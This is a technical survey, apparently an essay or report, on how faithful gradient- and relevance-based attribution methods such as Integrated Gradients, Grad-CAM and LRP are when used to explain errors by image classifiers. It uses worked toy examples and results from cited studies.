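# Reliability of backward-propagation attribution methods for explaining vision network failures

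## What backward-propagation scores are and what a failure explanation must show

Backward-propagation attribution methods explain a neural network's output for a particular input. They work back from that output through the network's layers, giving each pixel or internal component a score for its contribution. Engineers and clinicians use them mostly after an error, such as when an in-car camera system wrongly estimates where the driver is looking, a detector misses a pedestrian, or a classifier labels a diseased lung as healthy. The scores take little computation and make persuasive pictures. It is much less certain that they show the reason for the error, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a reason.

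### From pixels to logits

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns a score for each class. It computes these scores through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. In vision networks this function is very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of values that shows where some pattern occurs. Each such grid is called a channel, and a layer usually has many. During training, an algorithm runs the network on labelled images and gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels.

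The last layer outputs a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The class with the largest logit therefore also has the largest probability, and is the network's answer.

### The backward pass

A backward pass runs through a network layer by layer, from the output to the input. Training uses one to work out how each weight should change, and attribution methods extend it to the pixels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the oldest version, in which a single backward pass computes the derivative of the output logit with respect to each pixel. This derivative is the rate at which the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly. It is one kind of attribution score, a number for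 how much an input feature or internal component contributed to a chosen output. Colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap.

Gradient-based scores are built from derivatives. Weight-based scores, also called relevance, divide the output at each layer among the earlier units in proportion to each unit's contribution (weight times activation). The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as a conservation rule, because the total stays the same from layer to layer. The two kinds of score can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. For example, suppose a unit computes 3u + v, with u = 1 and v = 5, so its output is 8. The gradient-based scores are 3 for u and 1 for v, because a small change in u moves the output three times as far as the same change in v. The weight-based scores are 3 for u and 5 for v, because v contributed 5 of the 8.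 Neither ranking is wrong, because gradient-based scores measure sensitivity, while weight-based scores measure shares of the output relative to a baseline (here zero) that represents the feature being absent.

Other methods only mask the input and observe the output. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image, RISE averages the output over many random masks, and LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs on masked copies. These methods work on any network, but they are slow. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran RISE with 5,000 forward passes per image in *PhaseWin*, whereas most backward methods need one or two passes.

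### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how closely its scores match what the network used, or by its plausibility, which is how right it looks to a person regardless of what the network used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stressed this distinction for systems that process text, but their argument does not depend on the input being text. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

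Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a fake system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would carry no information about which words the model relied on. Human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) likewise concludes that user studies can assess plausibility but that faithfulness must be assessed another way.

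One of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines is not to test faithfulness against human annotations of the right evidence, since an explanation method has to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones. When a network misclassifies a photograph, a heatmap that highlights the object is no sign that the method is working. Yet there was little other evidence for the early gradient methods, and Chaszczewicz notes that their inventors compared them by eye.

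Ablation and stability tests are more direct checks. In an ablation, the experimenter switches off or replaces a pixel or component and records how the output changes. If removing a high-scoring region doesn't change the output, the score was wrong. Stability tests measure how much scores change when the image, network or method is altered in ways that should not matter. Both are proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advised asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful in general. That seems right, and for an engineer diagnosing failures, the relevant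 inputs are the ones the network got wrong.

### Three questions about an error

Someone who asks why a network got an image wrong may want to know any of three things:

- Which pixels supported this output?
- Why did the network give this output and not the correct one?
- What defect in the data or the model caused the error?

An ordinary heatmap is computed for one class, so at best it can show an engineer which pixels support that class. A toy network illustrates this limit. Suppose its last layer receives two features, *a*, which responds to wheels, and *b*, which responds to an upright human figure. The cyclist logit is 3a + 3b and the pedestrian logit is 2a + 3b. The photograph shows a pedestrian standing by a parked bicycle, so a = b = 1. The cyclist logit is then 6 and the pedestrian logit is 5, so the network wrongly outputs "cyclist", with a probability of about 73%.

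| Feature | Score for "cyclist" | Score for "pedestrian" | Score for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (wheels) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b (human figure) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 1 |

With both features at 1, gradient-based and weight-based scores are the same. The heatmap for "cyclist" would be equally bright on the wheels (*a*) and on the person (*b*). Both features supported the output, but the person added 3 to each logit. Those two contributions cancel, so only the wheels explain why cyclist beat pedestrian. Ablation shows the same thing. Setting *b* to zero lowers the cyclist logit from 6 to 3 and the pedestrian logit from 5 to 2, so the network makes the same error by the same margin. Setting *a* to zero ties the logits at 3. The wheels therefore account for the whole lead, though removing them does not by itself produce the right answer.

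*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives a general form of the argument. Adding the same amount to one feature's weight in every class shifts every logit equally, so no probability changes. In the toy example, adding 10 to *b*'s contribution to both logits raises them to 16 and 15. The score of *b* for "cyclist" rises from 3 to 13, while its score for the difference between the logits stays at 0. A one-class score can therefore change greatly without any change in the decision it is meant to explain.

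Philosophers have long argued that "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?" *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels a crow. Citing the beak, feathers, wings and feet explains the label poorly, because a magpie has them too. By 2020, *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* had applied this contrastive form to heatmaps, using Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that scores regions of an image instead of single pixels.

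Real networks behave much like the toy example. In Wang and Wang's opening example, a network gives a photograph of a black-footed albatross a 73% probability of being a northern fulmar and a 22% probability of being an albatross. Grad-CAM highlights the bird for both classes. Blurring the pixels that count against "albatross" should raise the albatross probability. Blurring the pixels identified by Grad-CAM's scores lowered it to about 1%, while using scores for the contrast between classes raised it to 84%. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already found a more extreme case in a weight-based method. Across three standard classifiers, its heatmaps were almost identical for the top three classes and even for a random selection of other classes. Such class-insensitive heatmaps cannot explain why a network favored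 one class over another.

With more than two classes, someone must choose what to compare the output with. Wang and Wang subtract the scores of the rival classes, each weighted by its probability, and prove that for gradient methods this amounts to starting the backward pass from the probability instead of the logit. In the toy network, starting from the cyclist probability multiplies the difference scores by 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20, which gives 0.20 for the wheels and 0 for the person. The correction takes almost no extra work, so it is odd that so much software starts from the logit by default.

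Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the work on bird photographs where the model gave its second-choice class a probability above 10%. Ordinary heatmaps for the top two classes again differed mainly in intensity. When they kept only the pixels that Grad-CAM scored in favour of the second-choice class and blurred the rest, that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46; with contrastive scores it rose to 0.76. These measurements replicated the original results, but the heatmaps did not look like the originals, probably because the first paper had not specified how it drew them. This gives some reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from how a heatmap looks.

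The same cancelling occurs with concepts, which are recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from a network's activations. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, attributed the difference between the logits for beagle and English foxhound, two classes that their network often confuses. Several concepts that matter for "beagle" raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled, and one pushed the decision towards foxhound, although a one-class ranking would have listed it as evidence for beagle. Across 202 class pairs, deleting concepts in order of their contrastive scores changed the logit difference more than deleting random concepts did. The advantage of contrastive scores over one-class rankings was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class.

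Backward-propagation scores are less reliable on errors than on successes even at identifying supporting pixels. Gu, Zhang and colleagues revealed images region by region, highest score first, and averaged the target class's probability along the way. For the image-and-text network CLIP, plain gradient scores reached 0.44 on correctly classified images. On misclassified images, they reached 0.26 for the wrong class the network chose and 0.10 for the true class it missed. A slow search over regions reached 0.82, 0.68 and 0.48 in the same three cases. Part of the drop on errors occurs because a missed class has a low probability to begin with, and the search has an advantage because it chooses regions by nearly the same measure that the test applies. Even allowing for this, the gradient scores failed to locate most of the recoverable evidence on misclassified images.

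### When the cause is outside the image

An engineer could learn from contrastive scores that the wheels led the network to choose "cyclist" over "pedestrian", but not why wheels count for 3 towards "cyclist" and 2 towards "pedestrian". The training set may have too few people standing near bicycles, or an annotator may have mislabelled some of them. A backward pass uses only the image, the weights and the activations, so two training histories that end in the same weights must give the same heatmap for the same image, even if they require different repairs.

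Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a classifier to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training images that contained sheep. The square was a spurious feature, correlated with the label but irrelevant to whether an animal was a sheep. On test images without squares, the network frequently classified sheep as cows. Grad-CAM, applied to one of these errors, mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the square that had caused the error, because the square was not in the image.

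To find it, Bacha and George compared the weight change that training on each training image would produce with the change that training on the test image would produce. They selected the most influential training images and propagated a gradient back to their pixels. These images were sheep with red squares, and the scores concentrated on the square. In a second case, which was not staged, the network had classified a sheep as a dog, and the search found a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a photograph containing both animals. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports a similar trace for a model that answers questions about images, where the training examples behind a wrong answer centred on conspicuous visual content tied to that answer. These are single illustrations, and in the sheep-and-cow case the experimenters knew what they were looking for, but they show that the relevant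 evidence can lie entirely outside the image on which the model failed.

### Kinds of failure

How much a heatmap can contribute therefore depends on the kind of failure. When the network picks the wrong class, the engineer can score the difference between the logits of the predicted class and the true class. A missed object is harder to handle because the detector has returned nothing at that spot, so the engineer must first choose an output from which to start the backward pass. When the network relies on a spurious feature, a heatmap can highlight that feature only if it is in the failing image. It can highlight a hospital's tag on an X-ray, for example, but not a missing red square. In images degraded by glare, darkness, rain on the lens or motion blur, the problem may affect every pixel. A heatmap cannot show that the whole picture was too dark, because it only ranks some places above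 others.

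## Gradient scores for pixels and regions

A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph is input to a network as 150,528 numbers, and one backward pass computes a derivative for each. The five most widely used methods all start from derivatives computed this way. They differ in where they evaluate the derivatives, what they multiply them by, and whether they propagate them all the way back to the pixels.

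### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case where the right scores are obvious. If a class score S is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, the size of each weight shows how much the score depends on that pixel. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but very close to a given image x⁰ it behaves almost like one:

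S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x⁰

The backward pass computes all the wᵢ together. It starts with the value 1 at the chosen logit. At each layer, a unit sums the values of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. A ReLU passes this total back if its input was positive and passes back zero otherwise. Simonyan and colleagues then took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, which gave a heatmap the same size as the image.

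"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" interprets a high score as marking a pixel where a small change would greatly affect the class score, and predicts that such pixels will lie on the object. To test this, the researchers used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects automatically, and entered the method in the 2013 localisation contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on hand-drawn boxes. High gradients apparently fall on objects fairly often, but this is weak evidence of which parts of the object the network used.

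Absolute values also hide the direction of the effect, so an engineer studying an error can't tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the wrong class's score. However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values made clearer pictures on ImageNet, probably because a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones.

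### Multiplying by the input

In a weighted sum, each pixel contributes its weight times its value to the total. Gradient times input extends this to deep networks by scoring each pixel as xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the plain gradient a local score and gradient times input a global one, which matches the earlier distinction between sensitivity and shares of the output.

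Multiplying gradients by pixel values makes heatmaps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the heatmap even where the gradients have none, which makes the heatmap more plausible but not more faithful. Pixels with the value zero also get a score of zero, whatever the network does with them. If zero encodes black, the heatmap will not highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises it.

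A more basic weakness is that the slope at one point can be a very bad guide to a large change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x for x below 1 and stays at 1 from x = 1 upwards, where the ReLU outputs zero. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Yet f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, and x, the only input, is responsible for the whole increase. This problem, called saturation, can occur wherever a unit in a network has already received more evidence than is needed to reach its full output. Sundararajan and colleagues blame it for gradient heatmaps that highlight irrelevant parts of a photograph.

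### Integrated Gradients

Their remedy was to collect slopes along the whole way from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x. For an image network the baseline is usually black, so the path is a fade from black to the photograph. Integrated Gradients averages each pixel's derivative over the fade and multiplies by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

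Here F is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. Software approximates the integral by averaging over 20 to 300 evenly spaced steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) call the method a smoother version of gradient times input in *Robust Explainability*. The two methods agree exactly when F is a weighted sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero.

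In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and x = 2, the path consists of the points 2α. The slope is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the rise in f.

The match is no accident. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

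The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property, called completeness, gives meaning to the magnitude and sign of the scores. If F is a probability, a pixel with a score of 0.2 accounts for an increase of 0.2 in that probability from the baseline. To check the calculation, Sundararajan and colleagues advise engineers to add up the scores and use more steps if the total is off.

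Completeness fixes only the total, however, so a method that gave the entire total to the top-left pixel would also satisfy it. How the total is divided depends on the path, as another of their examples shows. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight path x₁ is always smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full score of 1 and gives x₂ zero. If we instead switch the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time, the second input switched gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path because it is simple and treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they admit that choosing between these two answers is somewhat subjective.

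### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. In the saturated example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the score from 1 to 0, because f(1) and f(2) are both 1 and there is no difference to attribute. Both scores are correct, since each measures the input's effect relative to a different baseline.

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every pixel that already equals the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get no credit, however steep the gradients along the path. If a detector relies on the shape of a pedestrian's black coat, the heatmap can highlight the lighter surroundings but not the coat. A white baseline would allow the coat to receive credit, but white pixels would then get none.

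Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image as the baseline because it signifies the absence of objects. They want a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal of its own, and they note that random noise would also qualify. A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because someone could minutely alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and a heatmap computed from that baseline would contain traces of the microscope. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. Since no attribution method is free of such assumptions, they want studies to report the baseline and path along with the heatmap. For a failure involving dark or bright objects, it would also make sense to compute the scores with two baselines and distrust any region that appears with only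 one of them.

An all-zero input represents different images under different pixel encodings, which can change a heatmap. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two classifiers of handwritten digits that gave identical outputs. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same pictures with values shifted to between −1 and 0. Gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, produced different heatmaps for the two classifiers because zero meant black in the first encoding and white in the second. Plain gradients produced the same heatmaps for both, as did Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline. Many vision networks take pixels from which the software has subtracted the average of the training images. For these networks, an all-zero input represents that average image, so an engineer who leaves the baseline at zero may not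 get the black image that the method's description suggests.

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient heatmaps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives were jumping about over tiny distances. They moved in small steps from one image to a copy that looked identical to a person, and found that a single pixel's derivatives swung sharply on the way, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. SmoothGrad averages the swings out:

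SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ [∂S/∂x at x + εₖ]

Each εₖ is a new sample of Gaussian noise covering the whole image. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and about 50 noisy copies. The output estimates the average slope over images close to the original.

They had no true answer to compare with, so they picked those settings and judged the method by eye, on a random sample of 200 images. Their evidence therefore concerns how plausible the results look, and they left open whether the speckle reflects something real about how the network works. Smoothing also has a drawback, because it samples some pixel values that no real image can have, as *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes.

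Averaging gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input does not fix saturation either. At x = 2 in the one-ReLU network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 moves only about one copy in 2,300 below x = 1, where the slope is nonzero. The average slope is therefore about 0.0004, whereas Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 gives 1.

### Logits, probabilities and differences

All these methods need an output to differentiate, and much software uses the logit of one class. Wang and Wang's argument about contrast already showed that adding the same amount to one feature's weight in every class changes a one-class score but no decision. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proved a much more general version. Take a network with logits zⱼ(x), and build a second one that adds the same function g(x) to all of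 them. The function can be anything that depends on the image. The second network's probability for class t is

exp(zₜ + g) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(zₜ) / [exp(g) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)] = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

which is the first network's probability. The two networks agree on every image, make the same errors and have the same training loss. Their logit gradients differ:

∇(zₜ + g) = ∇zₜ + ∇g

Because g is arbitrary, so is the added term. Choosing g = h − zₜ turns the logit of class t into h, which could be the total brightness of the top-left corner. The gradient heatmap for class t would then highlight only that corner, even though the network's decisions would be unchanged. Training does not prevent this, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Integrated Gradients computed from a logit has the same problem, because the scores for g are added to the scores for the logit.

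A logit gradient alone is therefore not evidence about a decision. It still tends to highlight sensible parts of the image in ordinary networks, where nobody has tampered with the logits. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest interpreting exp(zⱼ(x)) as proportional to how likely the image x is to occur together with class j. Under this interpretation, the logit gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class, whereas the decision depends on how the classes compare.

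To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A training penalty made one version's implied image probabilities fit the data better, and a different penalty made another version's fit worse. The better-fitting network's gradients were better at identifying pixels that could be erased without hurting accuracy, and the worse-fitting network's gradients did worst. The better-fitting network's gradients even outperformed the original network's own gradients at identifying pixels the original network could do without. That would be hard to explain if a logit heatmap mainly recorded how its own network classifies images. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

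Differentiating something else removes the ambiguity. In a difference between two logits, g cancels by subtraction. For a probability, Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive

∇pₜ = pₜ (∇zₜ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ)

Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term in the brackets and subtracts Σⱼ pⱼ∇g. The probabilities sum to 1, so the subtracted sum is also ∇g and the two cancel. The bracketed expression is the weighted contrast between classes whose value Eriksson and colleagues confirmed in their replication.

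Using probabilities brings back saturation, though. With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. That factor was about 0.20 in the cyclist example, but it falls to about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the gradient nearly disappears when the network is confidently wrong. Rescaling the heatmap to full brightness hides the shrinkage, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can outweigh gradients this small. The gradient of the logit difference doesn't include this factor, so the logit difference seems the safer starting point when an engineer knows both the wrong class and the right one.

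The score can also be the logarithm of the true class's probability. Its gradient is the bracket in the formula above without the pₜ in front, so it stays usable when the network assigns the true class a probability near zero. Lerma and Lucas found that Grad-CAM heatmaps barely changed when they used log-probabilities instead of probabilities. This is expected, because the two gradients differ only by the constant factor pₜ on a single image. In their example, a path-based method gave different maps because pₜ changes along the path.

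Practical advice conflicts. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for Grad-CAM because its gradients can vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the Grad-CAM family did better when explaining probabilities and integration-based methods did better when explaining logits. Neither was consistently better for plain gradient methods. The logit argument proves what can go wrong, while a benchmark measures how often it does in the networks tested, so the two need not agree. Logits also became the default partly by accident. Simonyan and colleagues preferred them for a different task, generating an image typical of a class, because a high probability can come from suppressing the other classes. That suppression is part of the explanation when the question is why one class beat another.

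Even with the shared function g removed, two networks that behave almost identically can have very different gradients, whichever output they are computed from. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, rapidly oscillating term, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10.

### What a gradient guarantees

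The plain gradient still has a theoretical defence. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) call a score locally faithful in sign if a positive score means that slightly raising the feature raises the class probability and slightly lowering it lowers the probability, with the reverse for a negative score. They prove that the gradient of the probability meets this standard for every differentiable classifier. No other method that meets it can give a feature the opposite sign to the gradient's.

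For the size of the scores, they require that

C(x + h) = C(x) + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + e(h)

where C is the class probability, h is a change to the input, the sᵢ are the scores, and the error e(h) shrinks faster than h does. Only the gradient satisfies this. The result is not surprising, because the requirement is very nearly the textbook definition of a derivative. It is still useful to have it stated, since it says precisely what a gradient heatmap is right about, namely the direction and rate of the output's response to small changes.

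A gradient's sign is reliable only for small changes to a feature, and how small depends on the image. Potyka and colleagues give the example of an anomaly detector that outputs 1/(1 + exp(−x²)), which is high when x is far from zero in either direction. At x = −0.5 the output is about 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but raising x further to 1 brings it to 0.73. No single score at −0.5 can have the right sign for both changes. If a classifier's output only rises or only falls with each feature, the gradient's sign is right over the whole range. Image networks are rarely like that, since a brighter pixel may count for a class in one picture and against it in another.

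The theory also explains why the two answers in the saturation example do not conflict. At x = 2, a gradient of 0 is perfectly faithful, because no change smaller than 1 affects f. Integrated Gradients measures the effect of a much larger change. Engineers diagnosing a failure usually have large changes in mind, such as removing the bicycle or cleaning the lens, and the local guarantee doesn't cover those. Potyka and colleagues restrict their case to continuous data and say gradients have been noisy in vision because pixels have whole-number values. Smilkov and colleagues saw the gradient swing between two images that look the same, which suggests that the guarantee may hold only for changes too small for a person to notice.

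### Grad-CAM and its losses

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided pixel-level speckle by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Channels that deep in the network tend to respond to whole parts of objects, and still keep a rough record of where those parts are. The computation has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the value Aₖ(i, j) of each channel k at each position. In VGG-16, an older standard classifier, every channel is a grid of 14 by 14 cells.
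2. Run a backward pass from the class logit S to get the derivative ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every cell.
3. Average the derivatives over the Z cells of each channel, giving one weight per channel: wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the channels using these weights and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j)).
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between cells.

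The heatmaps separate classes well. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each class covers the matching animal. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes on ImageNet photographs, the error rate for the top class was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients.

The standard recipe starts from a logit, so the shift by g can change its result. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) used this shift to make a network's logit-based Grad-CAM maps highlight the top-left corner without changing its outputs or its probability-based maps.

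Enlarging the grid gives the heatmap smooth contours by interpolation but adds no new information. A 14 by 14 map holds 196 numbers and the heatmap has 50,176 pixels, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which may contain a whole distant pedestrian. The position is also approximate, because repeated convolutions let a cell respond to pixels well outside its own square. Step 4 discards regions that count against the class on balance, but those may be the regions someone needs to see when the network has missed the right answer.

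The averaging in step 3 does more damage. Imagine a channel with only two cells, in a network whose later layers use the upper cell and ignore the lower one:

| | Upper cell | Lower cell |
|---|---|---|
| Channel value | 1 | 3 |
| Derivative of the logit | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM score (average derivative 1 × value) | 1 | 3 |
| Derivative × value, cell by cell | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM scores the ignored cell three times as high as the one the network used. If the derivatives had been 2 and −2, they would have averaged to zero and the channel would have contributed nothing to the map.

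Averaging the derivatives changes nothing in many classifiers, including ResNets. These networks average each channel over all positions and then apply one weight per channel and class, so the derivative is already the same in every cell. VGG-16 gives every cell its own weights in the layers that follow, so the derivatives can differ between cells as much as they do in the table.

### A region the network cannot see

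Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau measured this effect in a trained network and reported it in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, a 2025 summary of their 2024 paper. In a version of VGG-16, they permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of the last convolutional grid to the rest of the network. Cells in the higher rows also respond to some of the pixels under those 9 rows, so only the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, were unable to affect the output. The network still classified ImageNet images reasonably well. Its first choice was right 66.5% of the time, against 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

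They then made two sets of test images, the first by pasting photographs together and the second with an image generator. Each image had one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part. A faithful heatmap would be completely dark in the hidden rows. To measure how far a map fell short, they took the square root of the sum of its squared scores in the hidden rows and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map.

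Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the pasted images and 21.6% on the generated ones. An evenly bright map would score about 49%, and a map scoring 22.7% has roughly 5% of its total squared brightness in the hidden rows. Most of the brightness was therefore in the area the network could see. But the results varied a lot between images, with a spread of 13.4 percentage points around the first average, and a user looking at one of the worse maps would conclude that the network had used an object it could not see. Six related methods also highlighted the hidden rows, with averages from 18.5% to 55.8%. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies derivatives and channel values cell by cell, as in the last row of the table, scored exactly 0% on both sets.

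Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the problem can arise without any training. For a simple network with random weights, more than 20 channels and the lower half of its last grid disconnected, the expected Grad-CAM score is above zero wherever the corresponding image patch is not blank, including in the disconnected half. The proof covers only untrained networks with a single layer after the convolutions, so the evidence that training doesn't remove the fault comes from the VGG-16 experiment. Grad-CAM passes the standard tests that randomise a network's weights, so those tests would not have caught this fault.

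A heatmap that covers a pedestrian the network missed can mislead someone explaining the failure. In a network like VGG-16, this heatmap could appear even if the later layers had made no use of that part of the image, though a reader would naturally assume that the network had responded to the pedestrian but misclassified it. Multiplying cell by cell removes this ambiguity without an extra backward pass, so there is little reason to keep the averaging in such networks.

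## Relevance scores passed back through the weights

Integrated Gradients makes its scores add up to the change in the output, but it needs dozens of backward passes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a weight-based method, aims to make its scores add up to a fixed total in a single backward pass by dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined LRP by a conservation requirement, which many different formulas can meet:

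f(x) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (last hidden layer) = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ (pixels)

Conservation alone does not rule out absurd explanations. Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing a linear classifier's output among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The scores add up to the output, but they all have the same sign, so an input that counted against the class looks like evidence for it. The meaning of an LRP heatmap therefore depends on which of several rules it uses to divide relevance.

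### Four rules for dividing relevance

Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight from unit i to unit j. Unit i then contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j. Adding up these contributions and unit j's constant, called its bias, gives zⱼ, the input to unit j's activation function. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Unit i's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds. A unit with zero activation contributes nothing to those units, so it receives no relevance.

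The bias takes a share of the relevance too, and that share never reaches the pixels. A worse problem arises when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3, 1 and −3.9, they sum to 0.1, and a unit with relevance 1 passes back 30, 10 and −39. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

The constant absorbs some relevance, so the total shrinks a little at each layer. The alpha-beta rule avoids the near-cancellation by dividing positive and negative contributions separately:

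Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The plus sign marks sums over positive contributions only, and the minus sign marks sums over negative ones. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with α + β = 1, so anyone comparing papers has to reverse the sign of β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions.

The four rules give quite different answers for the same unit. In this example the unit has no bias, its three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −3, and its relevance is 1:

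| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.25) | 2.4 | 0.8 | −2.4 | 0.8 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| z+ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

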